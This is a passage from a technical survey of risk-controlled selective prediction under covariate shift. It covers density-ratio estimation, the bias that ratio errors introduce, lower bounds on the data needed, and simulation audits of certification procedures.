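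Below the frontier, the slack is the distance $s = \beta^* - \beta$. Let $r$ be the amount by which the error rate just below the frontier exceeds the limit, here $17\% - 7\% = 10$ points. The remaining budget at the floor is then $rs$. For a floor of 40%, this is $0.10 \times 0.128 = 0.0128$, the same small gap that the tests of the strict threshold had to detect.

With known density ratios, the user can certify both promises once the numbers of labeled source examples $n$ and unlabeled target inputs $m$ are at least of the order

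$$n \sim \frac{\beta}{(rs)^2}, \qquad m \sim \frac{\beta}{s^2}.$$

These rates omit constants, logarithms and factors that depend on $B$. They also assume that the list contains a threshold safely between the floor and the frontier. The risk guarantee requires enough labeled data to detect a budget of size $rs$. The coverage guarantee requires only enough unlabeled data to detect a difference in coverage of size $s$. With $r = 0.1$, these rates call for 100 times as many labeled examples as unlabeled ones.

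Both requirements rise steeply as the floor approaches the frontier:

| Coverage floor | Slack | Remaining error budget | Data needed, relative to a 40% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12.8 points | 1.28 points | 1 |
| 45% | 7.8 points | 0.78 points | 3 |
| 50% | 2.8 points | 0.28 points | 26 |
| 52% | 0.8 points | 0.08 points | 330 |

Lowering the coverage floor from 52% to 45% would cut the data required by a factor of about 110. For an operator close to the frontier, accepting slightly lower coverage or improving the model may therefore be cheaper than buying labels.

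When the procedure returns no threshold, the test results can suggest what data to collect. If no threshold passes the coverage test, more unlabeled inputs may help. If some thresholds pass it but all of these fail the risk test, the user probably needs more labels. Neither will help if the coverage floor lies above the frontier, and the user can't tell whether it does from the lack of a threshold alone. The measured frontiers for question answering, described later, are well below the operator's floor.

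If the ratios are known, the labeled source sample can be used for both the risk and coverage guarantees, because the weighted fraction of source examples that the classifier answers also estimates target coverage. At the strict threshold, this estimate has a variance of 0.34 per source example, compared with 0.24 per target input. The roughly 1,900 labels needed for the risk test would therefore be more than enough to show that coverage is above 35%, without any unlabeled target data.

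### Two worlds that look the same

*Certify or Refuse* proves that the data requirements are necessary by constructing pairs of scenarios that cannot be told apart using a small sample. The guarantee can be met in only one scenario of each pair.

Take a risk level of 20% and a coverage floor of 40%, with no shift. The confidence score puts the safest fifth of the inputs first:

| | Error rate, safest fifth | Error rate, all others | Risk at 40% coverage | Highest coverage at 20% risk |
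|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 14.5% | 25% | 19.75% | 42% |
| Second world | 15.5% | 25% | 20.25% | 38% |

In the first world, the user could certify the floor with 2 points of slack. In the second, every threshold violates one of the two guarantees, so a valid procedure may certify with probability at most $\delta$. The inputs have the same distribution in both worlds, so unlabeled data can't help tell them apart. The only evidence is a difference of one percentage point in the error rate on a fifth of the labeled examples.

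With fewer than about 1,600 labels, the probability of any event differs by at most 1/4 between the two worlds. A procedure that certified more than half the time in the first world would certify more than a quarter of the time in the second, which would break any guarantee with $\delta \le 1/8$. With so few labels, every valid procedure must therefore refuse to certify at least half the time in the first world, even though a suitable threshold exists there.

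A second pair of worlds shows why unlabeled data matter. The source and all error rates stay as in the first world, but in the alternative the safest group makes up 18.2% of the target instead of 20%, and low-confidence inputs make up the difference. The highest coverage at 20% risk falls to 38.2%, below the floor. Labeled source data have the same distribution in both worlds, so the two can be distinguished only by using target inputs. With fewer than about 80 of these inputs, every valid procedure must again refuse at least half the time in the first world, where the promise could be kept.

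In general, these constructions give the same rates for $n$ and $m$ as the positive result. The requirements on both $n$ and $m$ come from the coverage floor. Without a floor, the user could answer only the safest group and would not have to determine what happens near 40% coverage. A low floor can still require a lot of data, because the requirement grows in proportion to $1/\beta$ if the slack stays at a fixed fraction of the floor.

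The theorem covers risk levels between 20% and 90% and floors up to 60%, so a 7% limit falls outside its stated range. The positive result assumes that the user knows the density ratios exactly, while the lower bound assumes that the user knows only $B$. The first pair of worlds would be just as hard with known ratios, because neither world involves a shift. The second pair would be easier, because the user could tell from the ratios how large the safest group is in the target. *Certify or Refuse* therefore gives no matching lower bound on the amount of unlabeled data needed when the ratios are known. A user who knows only $B$ cannot attain the positive result's rates for every possible shift, and estimating the ratios requires more data.

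## What errors in the density ratios do to the guarantee

A company that designs its own labeled sample may know the density ratios exactly, but a hospital that starts receiving scans from a new machine must estimate them from labeled scans from the old machine and unlabeled scans from the new one. If the estimates are wrong, the test measures the risk on a distribution other than the target. Collecting more source labels makes that measurement more precise but doesn't correct the error.

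### Estimating ratios from unlabeled inputs

A common method is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Suppose it trains on equal numbers of both, and let $g(x)$ be its estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the source. Then

$$\hat w(x) = \frac{1}{g(x)} - 1.$$

In the running example, hard questions make up 20% of the source and 60% of the target, so a quarter of the hard questions in the pool come from the source. The formula gives a ratio of $1/0.25 - 1 = 3$, which matches the true ratio of 60% to 20%. Where source inputs are rare, a small error in the classifier's probability can change the ratio a lot. If the true probability that an input comes from the source is 1% and the classifier estimates 2%, the estimated ratio is 49 instead of 99.

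All reweighting relies on the fact that, with the right weights, the weighted source average of any function equals its target average. Kernel mean matching looks for weights that make this as nearly true as possible for a large family of functions at once. The family is defined by a kernel, a measure of how similar two inputs are.

Least-squares fitting looks for the function $r$ with the smallest mean squared distance from the true ratio on the source. This seems to require knowing $w$, but expanding the square gives

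$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[(r-w)^2] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[r^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[r] + \text{constant},$$

because $\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w\,r] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[r]$. The user can estimate both remaining averages from unlabeled inputs. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift*, review these estimators and propose a neural network that must also satisfy two properties of true ratios: they average to one on the source, and they reproduce chosen target averages. They split the error of a weighted risk estimate into a sampling error, which shrinks as labels accumulate, and a bias from the ratios, which does not.

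### High dimension and unbounded ratios

The easiest method to analyze divides the inputs into bins and compares the fractions of source and target inputs that fall in each, so binomial confidence intervals apply directly. But the bins must be small enough for the ratio to be nearly constant inside them, and the number of such bins grows exponentially with the number of features. Splitting each of 20 features in two already gives about a million bins. Park and colleagues work with 2,048 features, so they instead group inputs by the output of a classifier that distinguishes source from target inputs. This gives them ten well-filled bins, but inputs with similar classifier outputs may not have similar true ratios.

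Ratios can also grow without limit. If source and target are normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 1, the ratio is $e^{x-1/2}$, which no finite $B$ bounds. Standard kernel methods can only represent bounded functions, so they cannot fit such a ratio directly. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, get around this by comparing the target with a mixture of source and target. If the target makes up a fraction $\lambda$ of the mixture, this relative ratio is

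$$\phi(x) = \frac{w(x)}{\lambda\, w(x) + 1 - \lambda},$$

which never exceeds $1/\lambda$. They estimate $\phi$ by a form of kernel mean matching, truncate the estimate just below its maximum, and convert it back into an ordinary ratio. The truncation is necessary because the last step magnifies errors. With an equal mixture, a relative ratio of 1.90 corresponds to $w = 19$ and one of 1.95 to $w = 39$.

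Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true ratio as the number of unlabeled samples grows. They assume that the ratio raised to some power greater than two has a finite average over the source distribution, and that the relative ratio is smooth in a sense tied to the kernel. Regression with the estimated ratios converges at close to the best possible rate only if the number of unlabeled inputs grows as a power of the number of labeled ones. A risk guarantee requires knowing how far off the ratios might be on a given dataset, and these convergence rates don't provide that.

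### The bias identity

Suppose the user fits $\hat w$ on separate data and then runs the linear test from the known-ratio case as if $\hat w$ were exact. With unlimited labels, the test would measure $\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[\hat w S(L-\alpha)]$ instead of $\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w S(L-\alpha)]$. Both averages are over the source, so they can be subtracted under one expectation. The ratios and the decision to answer depend only on the input, so $L$ can be replaced by $\eta(X)$, the probability of an error on that input:

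$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[\hat w S(L-\alpha)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w S(L-\alpha)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\bigl[(\hat w - w)\,S\,(\eta-\alpha)\bigr].$$

*Certify or Refuse* bases its correction for estimated ratios on this identity. Errors in the ratios don't matter for inputs where the classifier abstains or its error probability is close to $\alpha$. The test becomes too lenient when the estimates are too low on risky inputs or too high on safe ones. The opposite errors make it too strict, which reduces coverage but leaves the guarantee intact.

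Estimates can easily be wrong in the lenient direction, for instance when a source-or-target classifier is underconfident and pulls all ratios toward one. Suppose it puts the probability that an easy question comes from the source at 57% instead of 67%, and for a hard question at 33% instead of 25%. The estimated ratios are then 0.75 and 2 instead of 0.5 and 3. They average to one on the source, as true ratios would. At the loose threshold, they give:

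| | True ratios | Estimated ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard questions | 0.5 and 3 | 0.75 and 2 |
| Wrong answers, as a share of the target | 5.94% | 5.16% |
| Target coverage | 66% | 74% |
| Selective risk | 9.0% | 6.97% |
| Average of the linear form | +0.0132 | −0.0002 |

The loose threshold now appears to meet the 7% limit. In the bias identity, easy questions contribute $0.25 \times 0.72 \times (0.04-0.07) = -0.0054$ and hard ones contribute $-1 \times 0.10 \times (0.15-0.07) = -0.0080$. The total bias is $-0.0134$, which slightly more than cancels the true excess of 0.0132.

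With a small sample, a test based on these ratios would rarely certify the loose threshold, which is unsafe, because the apparent margin is tiny. The chance rises as the user adds labels. With slightly worse estimates of 0.8 and 1.8, the apparent risk is 6.6%, and by a normal approximation, a test with about 20,000 labels would certify the loose threshold half the time. With unlimited labels, the user would certify it almost surely, whatever $\delta$ they chose.

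Unlabeled target inputs can reveal some of these errors. Here the estimated ratios imply a coverage of 74%, but the classifier answers only 66% of the target questions. Dividing the weighted errors by the observed coverage gives a risk of 7.8%, so the loose threshold fails. If there are only two types of question, ratios that average to one and reproduce the observed coverage must be the true ones, but with many types, ratios can meet both conditions and still give too little weight to the questions the model gets wrong.

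### Why a safe allowance leads to refusal

The natural repair is to subtract the largest possible bias before certifying anything. Since $\eta - \alpha$ always lies between $-1$ and $1$, the bias is at most the mean absolute ratio error over answered inputs:

$$\bigl|\text{bias}\bigr| \le \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\bigl[|\hat w - w|\,S\bigr].$$

At the loose threshold this is $0.25 \times 0.72 + 1 \times 0.10 = 0.28$, about 20 times the actual bias. No classifier could offset nearly that much. Even one that made no errors would have a linear average of $-\alpha$ times its coverage, so the largest possible reserve here is $0.07 \times 0.66 = 0.046$.

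It is correct to refuse the loose threshold, but the strict one is also refused, because its allowance is 0.18 and its reserve could not exceed 0.028 even with no errors. The allowance divided by coverage is the average relative error of the ratios over the target inputs that the classifier answers. A threshold can pass only if this error is below $\alpha$. At a 7% risk level, the ratios would have to be within 7% of the truth on average, and an error of the full 7% would leave no room for the model's mistakes or for sampling error.

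Treating overestimates and underestimates of the ratio separately reduces the allowance at the loose threshold from 0.28 to 0.106, which is still more than twice the largest possible reserve. A ratio that is one unit too high can hide at most $\alpha$, because in the worst case all the affected answers are right, while one that is one unit too low can hide up to $1-\alpha$.

For prediction sets with an average guarantee, Pournaderi cites a result by Lei and Candès that limits the loss of coverage to half the mean absolute ratio error over all source inputs. In the example this is $0.5 \times (0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 1) = 0.20$, so sets designed to contain the true label 93% of the time are guaranteed to do so only 73% of the time. For a guarantee that holds with high probability, Pournaderi proves that the miss rate exceeds $\alpha$ by at most the usual sampling margin plus a bias, which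 is no larger than half the same mean error.

The true bias may be much smaller than the bound. Pournaderi shows that ratio errors matter only to the extent that they correlate with the nonconformity score. If the estimates are wrong about a feature unrelated to the model's errors, they do no harm. In the example, the estimated ratios change the share of wrong answers at the loose threshold by only 0.78 percentage points, while the bound allows for 20. But a user cannot assume the smaller figure. The calibration data and estimated ratios would be the same if the ratios were exactly right for the target, so the user cannot tell from them which case applies.

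### Ratio intervals

Park and colleagues avoid the crude allowance by using the labels. They assume the user has an interval for each calibration example's density ratio, and that all the intervals contain the true ratios with probability at least $1-\delta_w$. Their method gives each example the worst value in its interval, which is the upper limit if the prediction is wrong and the lower limit if it is right. It then runs rejection sampling with these values at failure probability $\delta_C$, so the whole procedure fails with probability at most $\delta_C + \delta_w$.

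They designed this for prediction sets, but the same choice is the worst case for selective risk, since the binomial p-value rises with each extra wrong answer and falls with each extra correct one. Suppose the intervals are 0.5 to 0.75 for easy questions and 2 to 3 for hard ones, wide enough to include both the true ratios and the mistaken ones. Then the worst-case risks are:

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
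|---|---|---|
| Weight of wrong answers, at upper limits | 0.018 | 0.067 |
| Weight of correct answers, at lower limits | 0.348 | 0.516 |
| Worst-case selective risk | 4.9% | 11.4% |
| True selective risk | 3.8% | 9.0% |

Only the strict threshold is now within the limit. Both thresholds failed under the absolute allowance because it covers the case where all the uncertain weight falls on wrong answers, but wrong answers are rare among the labeled examples above the strict threshold. The margin is still smaller than when the ratios are known, so with $\delta_C = \delta_w = 2.5\%$ it takes roughly 5,000 labels before the strict threshold typically passes, instead of 1,400.

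The difficulty is getting intervals that really contain the true ratios. Park and colleagues compute binomial limits for the share of source inputs in each bin, $p$, and the share of target inputs, $q$. They then widen the interval to allow for variation inside the bin:

$$\frac{\max\{0,\, q_{\text{low}} - E\}}{p_{\text{high}} + E} \;\le\; w(x) \;\le\; \frac{q_{\text{high}} + E}{\max\{0,\, p_{\text{low}} - E\}}.$$

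The constant $E$ limits how much each density can vary within a bin. Even if the user knew the shares exactly, an $E$ of 0.01 would turn the ratio of 3 for hard questions into an interval from 2.8 to 3.2. With $E = 0.1$ the interval would run from 1.7 to 7, and with $E = 0.2$ it would have no upper limit.

The guarantee therefore depends on $E$, which cannot be set from data. Park and colleagues write that there is no systematic way to choose it, because estimating it would require estimating densities in 2,048 dimensions. They use 0.001 and report that a wide range of values kept the error within its limit in their tests. This is encouraging for those datasets, but it does not show that the intervals contained the true ratios.

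### A histogram with a computable allowance

*Certify or Refuse* makes a stronger assumption and in return computes everything else from data. Before seeing the data, the user divides the inputs into $K$ cells, on each of which the true ratio is supposed to be exactly constant. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Split both the labeled source sample and the unlabeled target sample in two.
2. On the first halves, estimate the ratio in each cell as the target share divided by the source share, with values above $B$ cut to $B$.
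3. Compute an allowance for each threshold, which bounds the mean absolute ratio error over the cells that the threshold accepts.
4. On the second half of the source sample, certify the risk only if an upper confidence bound on the linear average lies below zero by at least the allowance.
5. On the second half of the target sample, check the coverage floor, which requires no ratios.

If the ratio is constant on each cell, the procedure violates either guarantee with probability at most $\delta$, for any sample size. But its allowance is again absolute, so the ratios must be very accurate. The number of source inputs needed to estimate them grows with $B^2K$. Each cell must also contain enough source inputs. With 100 cells and 2.5% of the failure probability reserved for the ratios, the expected number in even the rarest cell must be at least 77.

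In the example, the allowance at the strict threshold would have to fall below the reserve of 0.0128. Getting it that low with the published formula takes about 2 million target inputs and nearly 20 million source inputs, even with only two types of question. Direct confidence intervals for the two proportions would bring the mean absolute error below the same level with about 20,000 of each. Much of the data requirement therefore comes from using a formula that has to cover any number of cells. The simulations in the next section show how often using this formula ends in refusal.

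If the ratio varies within a cell, it introduces another bias, which *Certify or Refuse* notes cannot be measured from inputs alone. Suppose a cell called "hard questions" contains both algebra and geometry, and the target has a larger share of geometry than the source. The estimated ratio is correct for the cell as a whole but too low for geometry. If the model is worse at geometry than at algebra, the test is too lenient.

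### Clipping, and why an observed maximum is not a bound

Very large ratios are the hardest to estimate, because they belong to inputs that the source sample hardly contains. Wang and Goel (2026), whose method Pournaderi summarizes, do not try to estimate them. They fit the clipped ratio $\min(w, C)$ for a chosen limit $C$, and enlarge the prediction sets to make up for the weight that clipping removes. Since true ratios average to one, the missing weight is

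$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\bigl[\max\{0,\, w - C\}\bigr] = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\bigl[\min(w, C)\bigr],$$

which the user can estimate from unlabeled source inputs. This works even for unbounded ratios.

Clipping removes little weight when large ratios are confined to a small group. In Pournaderi's subgroup case, 0.05% of the source has a ratio of 21, and clipping at 5 removes only 0.8% of the weight while cutting the range of the weights by a factor of four. But in the running example, clipping the hard questions at 2 removes 20% of the weight. The missing-weight formula assumes that the fitted function is close to the clipped ratio. The mistaken estimates of 0.75 and 2 don't meet this assumption, but they average to one, so a user who applied the formula to them would conclude that no weight was missing.

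Many of the finite-sample tests also need a ratio bound $B$. Pournaderi warns that the largest ratio in the sample does not certify one. In the subgroup case, a sample of 1,000 source inputs contains no member of the subgroup 61% of the time, and its largest ratio is then 0.99, although the true maximum is 21. If the ratios are themselves estimates, their maximum may reflect the fitting method more than the shift.

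Using too small a $B$ in rejection sampling has the same effect as clipping the ratios at $B$ without correcting for it. If the user in the example knew the ratios but set $B = 2$, the kept sample would contain equal numbers of easy and hard questions instead of 40% and 60%. The loose threshold's risk would appear to be 7.9% instead of 9.0%. Park and colleagues take $B$ from the upper ends of their intervals, which is valid if the intervals are, so this choice also depends on $E$.

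### Asymptotic guarantees and double robustness

SCoRE loses its finite-sample guarantee when the density ratios are estimated. Bai and Jin prove that its marginal and selective deployment risks are still at most $\alpha$ in the limit if the mean squared error of the estimated ratios on the source goes to zero. The proof also requires that the ratios be fitted on independent data and that the risk cross $\alpha$ cleanly as the threshold changes. The theorems don't bound how far the risk may exceed $\alpha$ at a given sample size, such as 1,000 labels.

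Bai and Jin's second result offers some protection if the ratio estimates do not converge. The user also fits a model $\hat\eta(x)$ of the probability of error and adjusts the weights to satisfy a balancing condition based on it. The risk guarantee then holds in the limit if either the ratios or the error model is right, a property called double robustness. Bai and Jin add the balancing step because, as they point out, this property is hard to establish for SCoRE with plain estimated ratios.

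The bias identity shows why balancing can help. Suppose the weighted source average of $S(\hat\eta - \alpha)$ equals its target average. Subtracting this from the identity leaves

$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\bigl[(\hat w - w)\,S\,(\eta - \hat\eta)\bigr].$$

The bias now depends on the product of the error in the density ratios and the error in the risk model, so it is zero if either error is zero and small if both are fairly small.

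A user can get the same product by adding a correction instead of adjusting the weights. They average the predicted $S(\hat\eta-\alpha)$ over the unlabeled target inputs, then use the weighted source labels only to correct the predictions. With the mistaken ratios of 0.75 and 2, and a model that predicts error rates of 5% for answered easy questions and 12% for hard ones (the true rates are 4% and 15%), the bias at the loose threshold falls from $-0.0134$ to $-0.0048$. The linear average becomes $+0.0084$, and the threshold correctly fails. But the ratios and the predicted error rates were both wrong, and with a smaller reserve the remaining bias could have changed the outcome.

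### What no procedure can do with only a ratio bound

Every correction so far assumes something about the ratios besides an upper bound, such as smoothness, constancy within cells or convergence. *Certify or Refuse* proves that some assumption of this kind is necessary. If the user knows only that the ratios are at most $B$, no valid procedure can reliably certify all the cases in which a suitable threshold exists, no matter how many labeled and unlabeled examples it gets.

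The proof uses a risk level and a coverage floor of 50% each. It divides part of the input space into a very large number of tiny cells, grouped in pairs. One cell in each pair is safer and the other riskier, and chance decides which is which. With one choice of the constants, the two kinds of world look like this:

| Inputs | Share of source | Error rate | Ratio, favorable worlds | Ratio, unfavorable worlds |
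|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe block | 25% | 46.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Safer cells of the pairs | 15.6% | 25% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Riskier cells of the pairs | 15.6% | 75% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| All others | 43.8% | 75% | 1 | 1 |

A classifier that answers the safe block and all the pairs has 56% coverage in both kinds of world. Its selective risk is 41.7% in the favorable worlds and 55.6% in the unfavorable ones, where no threshold meets both requirements.

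To tell the two kinds of world apart, the user must learn whether the riskier cells are more or less common in the target. Source labels carry information about which cells are risky, and unlabeled target inputs carry information about which are common. The user can combine this information only if a labeled source example and a target input fall into the same pair. With 1,000 of each and 20 million cells, the chance that this happens even once is about 1%. If it doesn't happen, the data have exactly the same distribution in both kinds of world. Larger samples do not help, because for any sample size there are worlds with enough cells to make such matches rare.

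Every valid procedure with $\delta \le 1/8$ must refuse at least half the time in some favorable world, by the same argument as for the two worlds in the previous section.

*Certify or Refuse* proves the theorem for any $B \ge 2$, but only at this risk level and coverage floor, not for other risk limits such as 7% or without a floor. The theorem does not rule out certification in easy cases. For example, if source errors are rare, a user who knows only $B$ can still certify the classifier by weighting every error by $B$, the largest possible ratio.

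Real error rates and ratios rarely alternate between millions of neighboring cells, but a user who dismisses the construction for this reason is assuming that the ratio or the error rate varies smoothly over the inputs. The two samples cannot confirm this assumption at a scale finer than the spacing between their points.

### Abstaining without ratios

Another line of work does not estimate ratios. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser et al., 2020) allows the target to differ from the source in any way, including inputs that never occur in the source. It assumes that the correct labels come, without noise, from some function in a known class. The class must have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination.

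Their algorithm first fits a function $h$ from the class to the labeled source data. It then searches for another function in the class that agrees with $h$ on the source data but disagrees with it on many unlabeled target inputs. The classifier abstains where the two disagree. The search repeats on the remaining target inputs until no such function is left. The true labeling function is itself in the class and agrees with $h$ on nearly all of the source data, so it can't disagree with $h$ on many of the answered target inputs, or the search would have continued. El-Yaniv and Wiener use similar reasoning in their strategy of answering only where all rules that fit the data agree.

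The result guarantees that wrong answers make up only a small fraction of all target inputs and that the classifier rarely abstains on source inputs. With enough data, both rates can be as low as the user likes. Coverage on the target is not guaranteed, so the classifier may abstain on almost every target input if the target looks nothing like the source. The error rate is measured over all target inputs, including those on which the classifier abstains, so limiting it does not directly limit selective risk. The same is true of a limit on marginal deployment risk.

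The search for disagreeing functions can be very slow. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) shows that it can be done efficiently whenever there is an efficient method for reliable learning, a simpler problem in which the learner must almost never make one of the two kinds of error. *Certify or Refuse* cites this work as another example of structure making an otherwise impossible problem solvable.

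The structure here is the known class of functions, which is a demanding requirement for the systems in this field. The guarantee applies to a function that the algorithm learns from the class, not to an arbitrary network trained by someone else. Large neural networks have such a high VC dimension that the sample sizes in the theory become impractical. Labels can also be noisy, in which case the correct label is no longer a fixed function of what the learner sees. This happens in the running example, where the model gets some questions wrong within every type it can recognize.

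## Simulations and constructed shifts

A researcher can create covariate shift by picking target examples from a labeled dataset with probabilities that depend on the input but not on the label. The distribution of the label given the input then stays the same, and the researcher can calculate the true density ratios from the selection probabilities and the actual risk from the target labels. If a sound procedure certifies an unsafe threshold, either the calibration sample was unlucky or the ratios it used were wrong. The researcher can tell which by rerunning the procedure with fresh samples or with the true ratios.

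These tests cannot show how real shifts behave, because the designer ensures that the covariate shift assumption holds, and a real change of domain may violate it. Constructed shifts also tend to depend on a single feature, such as a credit score or a molecular weight, so their density ratios are simpler than those between, say, two hospitals.

### Fraud detection with estimated ratios

Almeida and colleagues tested their weighted version of Learn then Test on the Bank Account Fraud dataset, which they split into three domains for clients with low, medium and high credit risk. A transaction's chance of being assigned to a domain depended only on the client's credit risk score, one of the model's inputs. They tuned the split to maximize the largest density ratio between any two domains while keeping each domain at 50,000 to 150,000 transactions. Each domain served as the target in turn, with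 the other two as the source.

The aim was to keep the false positive rate, the share of legitimate transactions that the model flags as fraud, below 5% with 95% confidence. Like selective risk, this is a conditional risk covered by the same theorem, but it averages over legitimate transactions instead of answered inputs. It is easier to control because the share of legitimate transactions does not depend on the threshold, and a stricter threshold can only lower the false positive rate.

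Almeida and colleagues had the true ratios but estimated them by kernel mean matching, as a user would have to, and took the largest estimate as the ratio bound. They calibrated 1,000 times on random subsamples of the source and recorded the 95th percentile of the false positive rate on the target. A valid method should keep this percentile at or below 5%.

Without weights, the percentile was about twice the intended level when the high-risk clients were the target. At the same threshold, the model flags a larger share of legitimate transactions in that group than in the low- and medium-risk groups. On those two groups, the unweighted method was too strict and missed fraud it could have caught.

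Both weighted methods, direct weighting with the betting test and rejection sampling, met the limit on the low and high domains. On the medium domain, the percentile was about 0.25 percentage points above the limit. Almeida and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimated ratios, which is plausible. Chance may also have contributed, because the largest subsamples held about 30,000 of the same 31,537 source transactions, so the runs share any peculiarities of that sample.

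Direct weighting missed less fraud on average than rejection sampling on all three domains because it keeps every label. This advantage depends on the ratio bound. In a further test with 10,000 calibration examples, Almeida and colleagues multiplied their bound by factors of up to three, and the betting test became steadily more cautious and missed more fraud. A test based on the normal approximation was unaffected because it uses no bound. The bound is therefore hard to choose, since the largest estimated ratio may be too low to be valid, and a generous safety factor makes the betting test miss more fraud.

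They also tried to reduce the variance of the weighted losses by subtracting a multiple of the weight, whose source average is known to be one. They used half of the labels to estimate the best multiple, which left too few for the test and made the results more conservative. For selective risk, the linear form can provide part of this variance reduction without using any labels to choose the multiple, because it equals the transformed loss minus $\alpha w$ and so fixes the multiple in advance.

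### An audit of 1,024 simulated settings

The fraud test shows how a method performs when it treats fairly good estimates of the ratios as exact. *Certify or Refuse* also measures what is lost by allowing for errors in the ratios. It simulates 1,024 settings, 256 at each of four shift intensities, with at least 1,000 runs per setting and a failure probability of 5%. A run counts as a violation if the procedure certifies a threshold that breaks either the risk limit or the coverage floor.

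| Procedure | Settings certified | Violations | Settings with significantly too many violations | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known ratios | 583 | 0 | 0 | Risk limit and floor |
| Estimated ratios with an allowance | 8 | 0 | 0 | Both, if the ratio is constant in each histogram cell |
| Plug-in method | 1,024 | 190,914 | 662 | Nothing when the ratios are wrong |
| No coverage floor | 112 | 107,157 | 108 | No floor |
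| Weighted conformal | 40 | 60,469 | 40 | Neither selective risk nor a floor |

The significance counts are corrected for testing many settings at once. A sixth procedure, designed for the worst case among a set of possible shifts, never certified anything.

The last two rows of the table reveal little about the methods in them, because the audit tests both against guarantees they were not designed to provide. Weighted conformal prediction controls how often a set misses the true label, and the other procedure has no floor. The plug-in result is more relevant, since many users would simply plug in estimated ratios. About 18% of its runs ended in a violation, more than three times the allowed rate. But this count combines broken risk limits with broken floors, so it does not show how many violations came from errors in the ratios.

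In 151 of the 583 settings certified with known ratios, fewer than 47 runs produced a certificate, so most runs ended in refusal even in those settings. The absence of violations is also a sign of caution, because a procedure that used its whole allowance would violate the guarantee in up to 5% of runs.

### What it costs to allow for ratio errors

*Certify or Refuse* gives sample sizes for a setting with a remaining error budget of 4.2 percentage points, more than three times the budget of the strict threshold in the running example. With known ratios, the procedure first certified something at a total sample of 4,096 and did so in every run at 16,384. With estimated ratios, these figures rose to 524,288 (128 times as many) and 1,048,576 (64 times as many). Part of this increase arises because the two procedures also differ in how they divide the failure probability and check the floor.

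The number of histogram cells made a large difference. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a certificate:

| Total sample | 4 cells | 8 cells | 16 cells | 32 cells | 64 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 million | 100% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| About 4 million | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Relative to the case of known ratios, the sample size needed for a first certificate grew almost in proportion to the number of cells. Four cells are few for any realistic input, but a finer histogram soon requires millions of examples. *Certify or Refuse* attributes this growth to the histogram method and does not prove that every method has this problem.

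A better test of the risk would not have helped much. One variant replaced the empirical Bernstein test with a betting test inspired by SCoRE and kept the rest of the construction, including the histogram and the allowance for ratio errors. It certified at least as often in every setting and more often in eight, but it did not increase the number of settings with regular certificates. The bottleneck therefore appears to be the rest of the construction, in large part the allowance.

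The absence of violations with estimated density ratios also depends on the histogram being correctly specified. In a simulation designed to make the procedure fail, the density ratio and the error rate varied together within histogram cells. The procedure could not detect this and, once the shift was strong enough, certified thresholds that violated the risk guarantee. It remained valid when the ratios were known.

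### Predicting how many labels a shift will require

*Certify or Refuse* compares two simple measures for predicting how many labels a shift will require, using 640 simulated worlds from one family, all with 5 points of slack and 100,000 unlabeled target inputs. The first measure is the ordinary effective sample size. The second uses only the weights of answered inputs, relative to the squared target coverage. Rank correlation is 1 if two quantities always rise together and near 0 if they are unrelated. The second measure's rank correlation with the number of labels needed was 0.94, and the first's was 0.03.

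This fits the theory, but the support is narrow. In a second family, the correlation fell to 0.50, partly because 162 of the 640 worlds reached the largest sample size tried. When the ratios were known, the number of labels needed hardly varied, so those results did not support the measure.

The simulations also measured how quickly the number of labels needed grows near the frontier. In a family that satisfies the theorem's assumptions, this number scaled as the slack to the power $-2.00$, so halving the slack quadrupled it, as predicted. In two other families, the powers were $-1.62$ and $-1.85$, so halving the slack multiplied the number of labels by 3.1 and 3.6, respectively.

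The absolute number of labels needed was much harder to predict. *Certify or Refuse* fitted the constants of its formula to the mildest shift and applied them to the three stronger ones. The predictions ranked the settings well, but were typically off by factors of 1.2, 1.9 and 3.4 as the shift grew stronger. Extrapolating from a pilot study on a mild shift could therefore badly underestimate the number of labels needed for a severe one.

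### Logistic and kernel estimates compared

Pournaderi distinguishes the bias that poor ratio estimates can introduce from the inflated safety margin they can cause by exaggerating the largest ratio. The experiments use prediction sets for a numerical outcome, so an error is an interval that misses the true value, and extra caution widens the intervals instead of increasing abstention.

In the simulation, inputs have five features, and the shift makes high values of the first feature more common. The true ratios range from 0.07 to 4.07, with a mean squared ratio of 2.1, so the shift is substantial. The noise in the outcome also depends on the first feature, so the shift affects how often the intervals miss. The aim is a miss rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence, using 2,000 calibration examples.

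Pournaderi estimated the ratios both with a logistic regression that separates source from target inputs and with a kernel method that estimates both densities and divides one by the other. The form of the logistic regression is exactly right for this shift.

| Estimate | Inputs from each domain | Largest estimated ratio | Worst-case bias | Actual bias | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 250 | 6.2 | 5.8 points | 0.3 points | 5.5 points |
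| Logistic | 1,000 | 6.5 | 5.8 points | 0.2 points | 5.7 points |
| Logistic | 4,000 | 4.5 | 2.0 points | 0.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Kernel | 1,000 | 36.5 | 18.9 points | 0.3 points | 19.6 points |

The worst-case bias is half the mean absolute error of the ratios. The actual bias, the largest error in the miss rate at any threshold, was so small that the simulation could barely measure it. Even the badly wrong kernel estimates hardly biased the result, because most of their errors involved features that have little to do with whether an interval misses.

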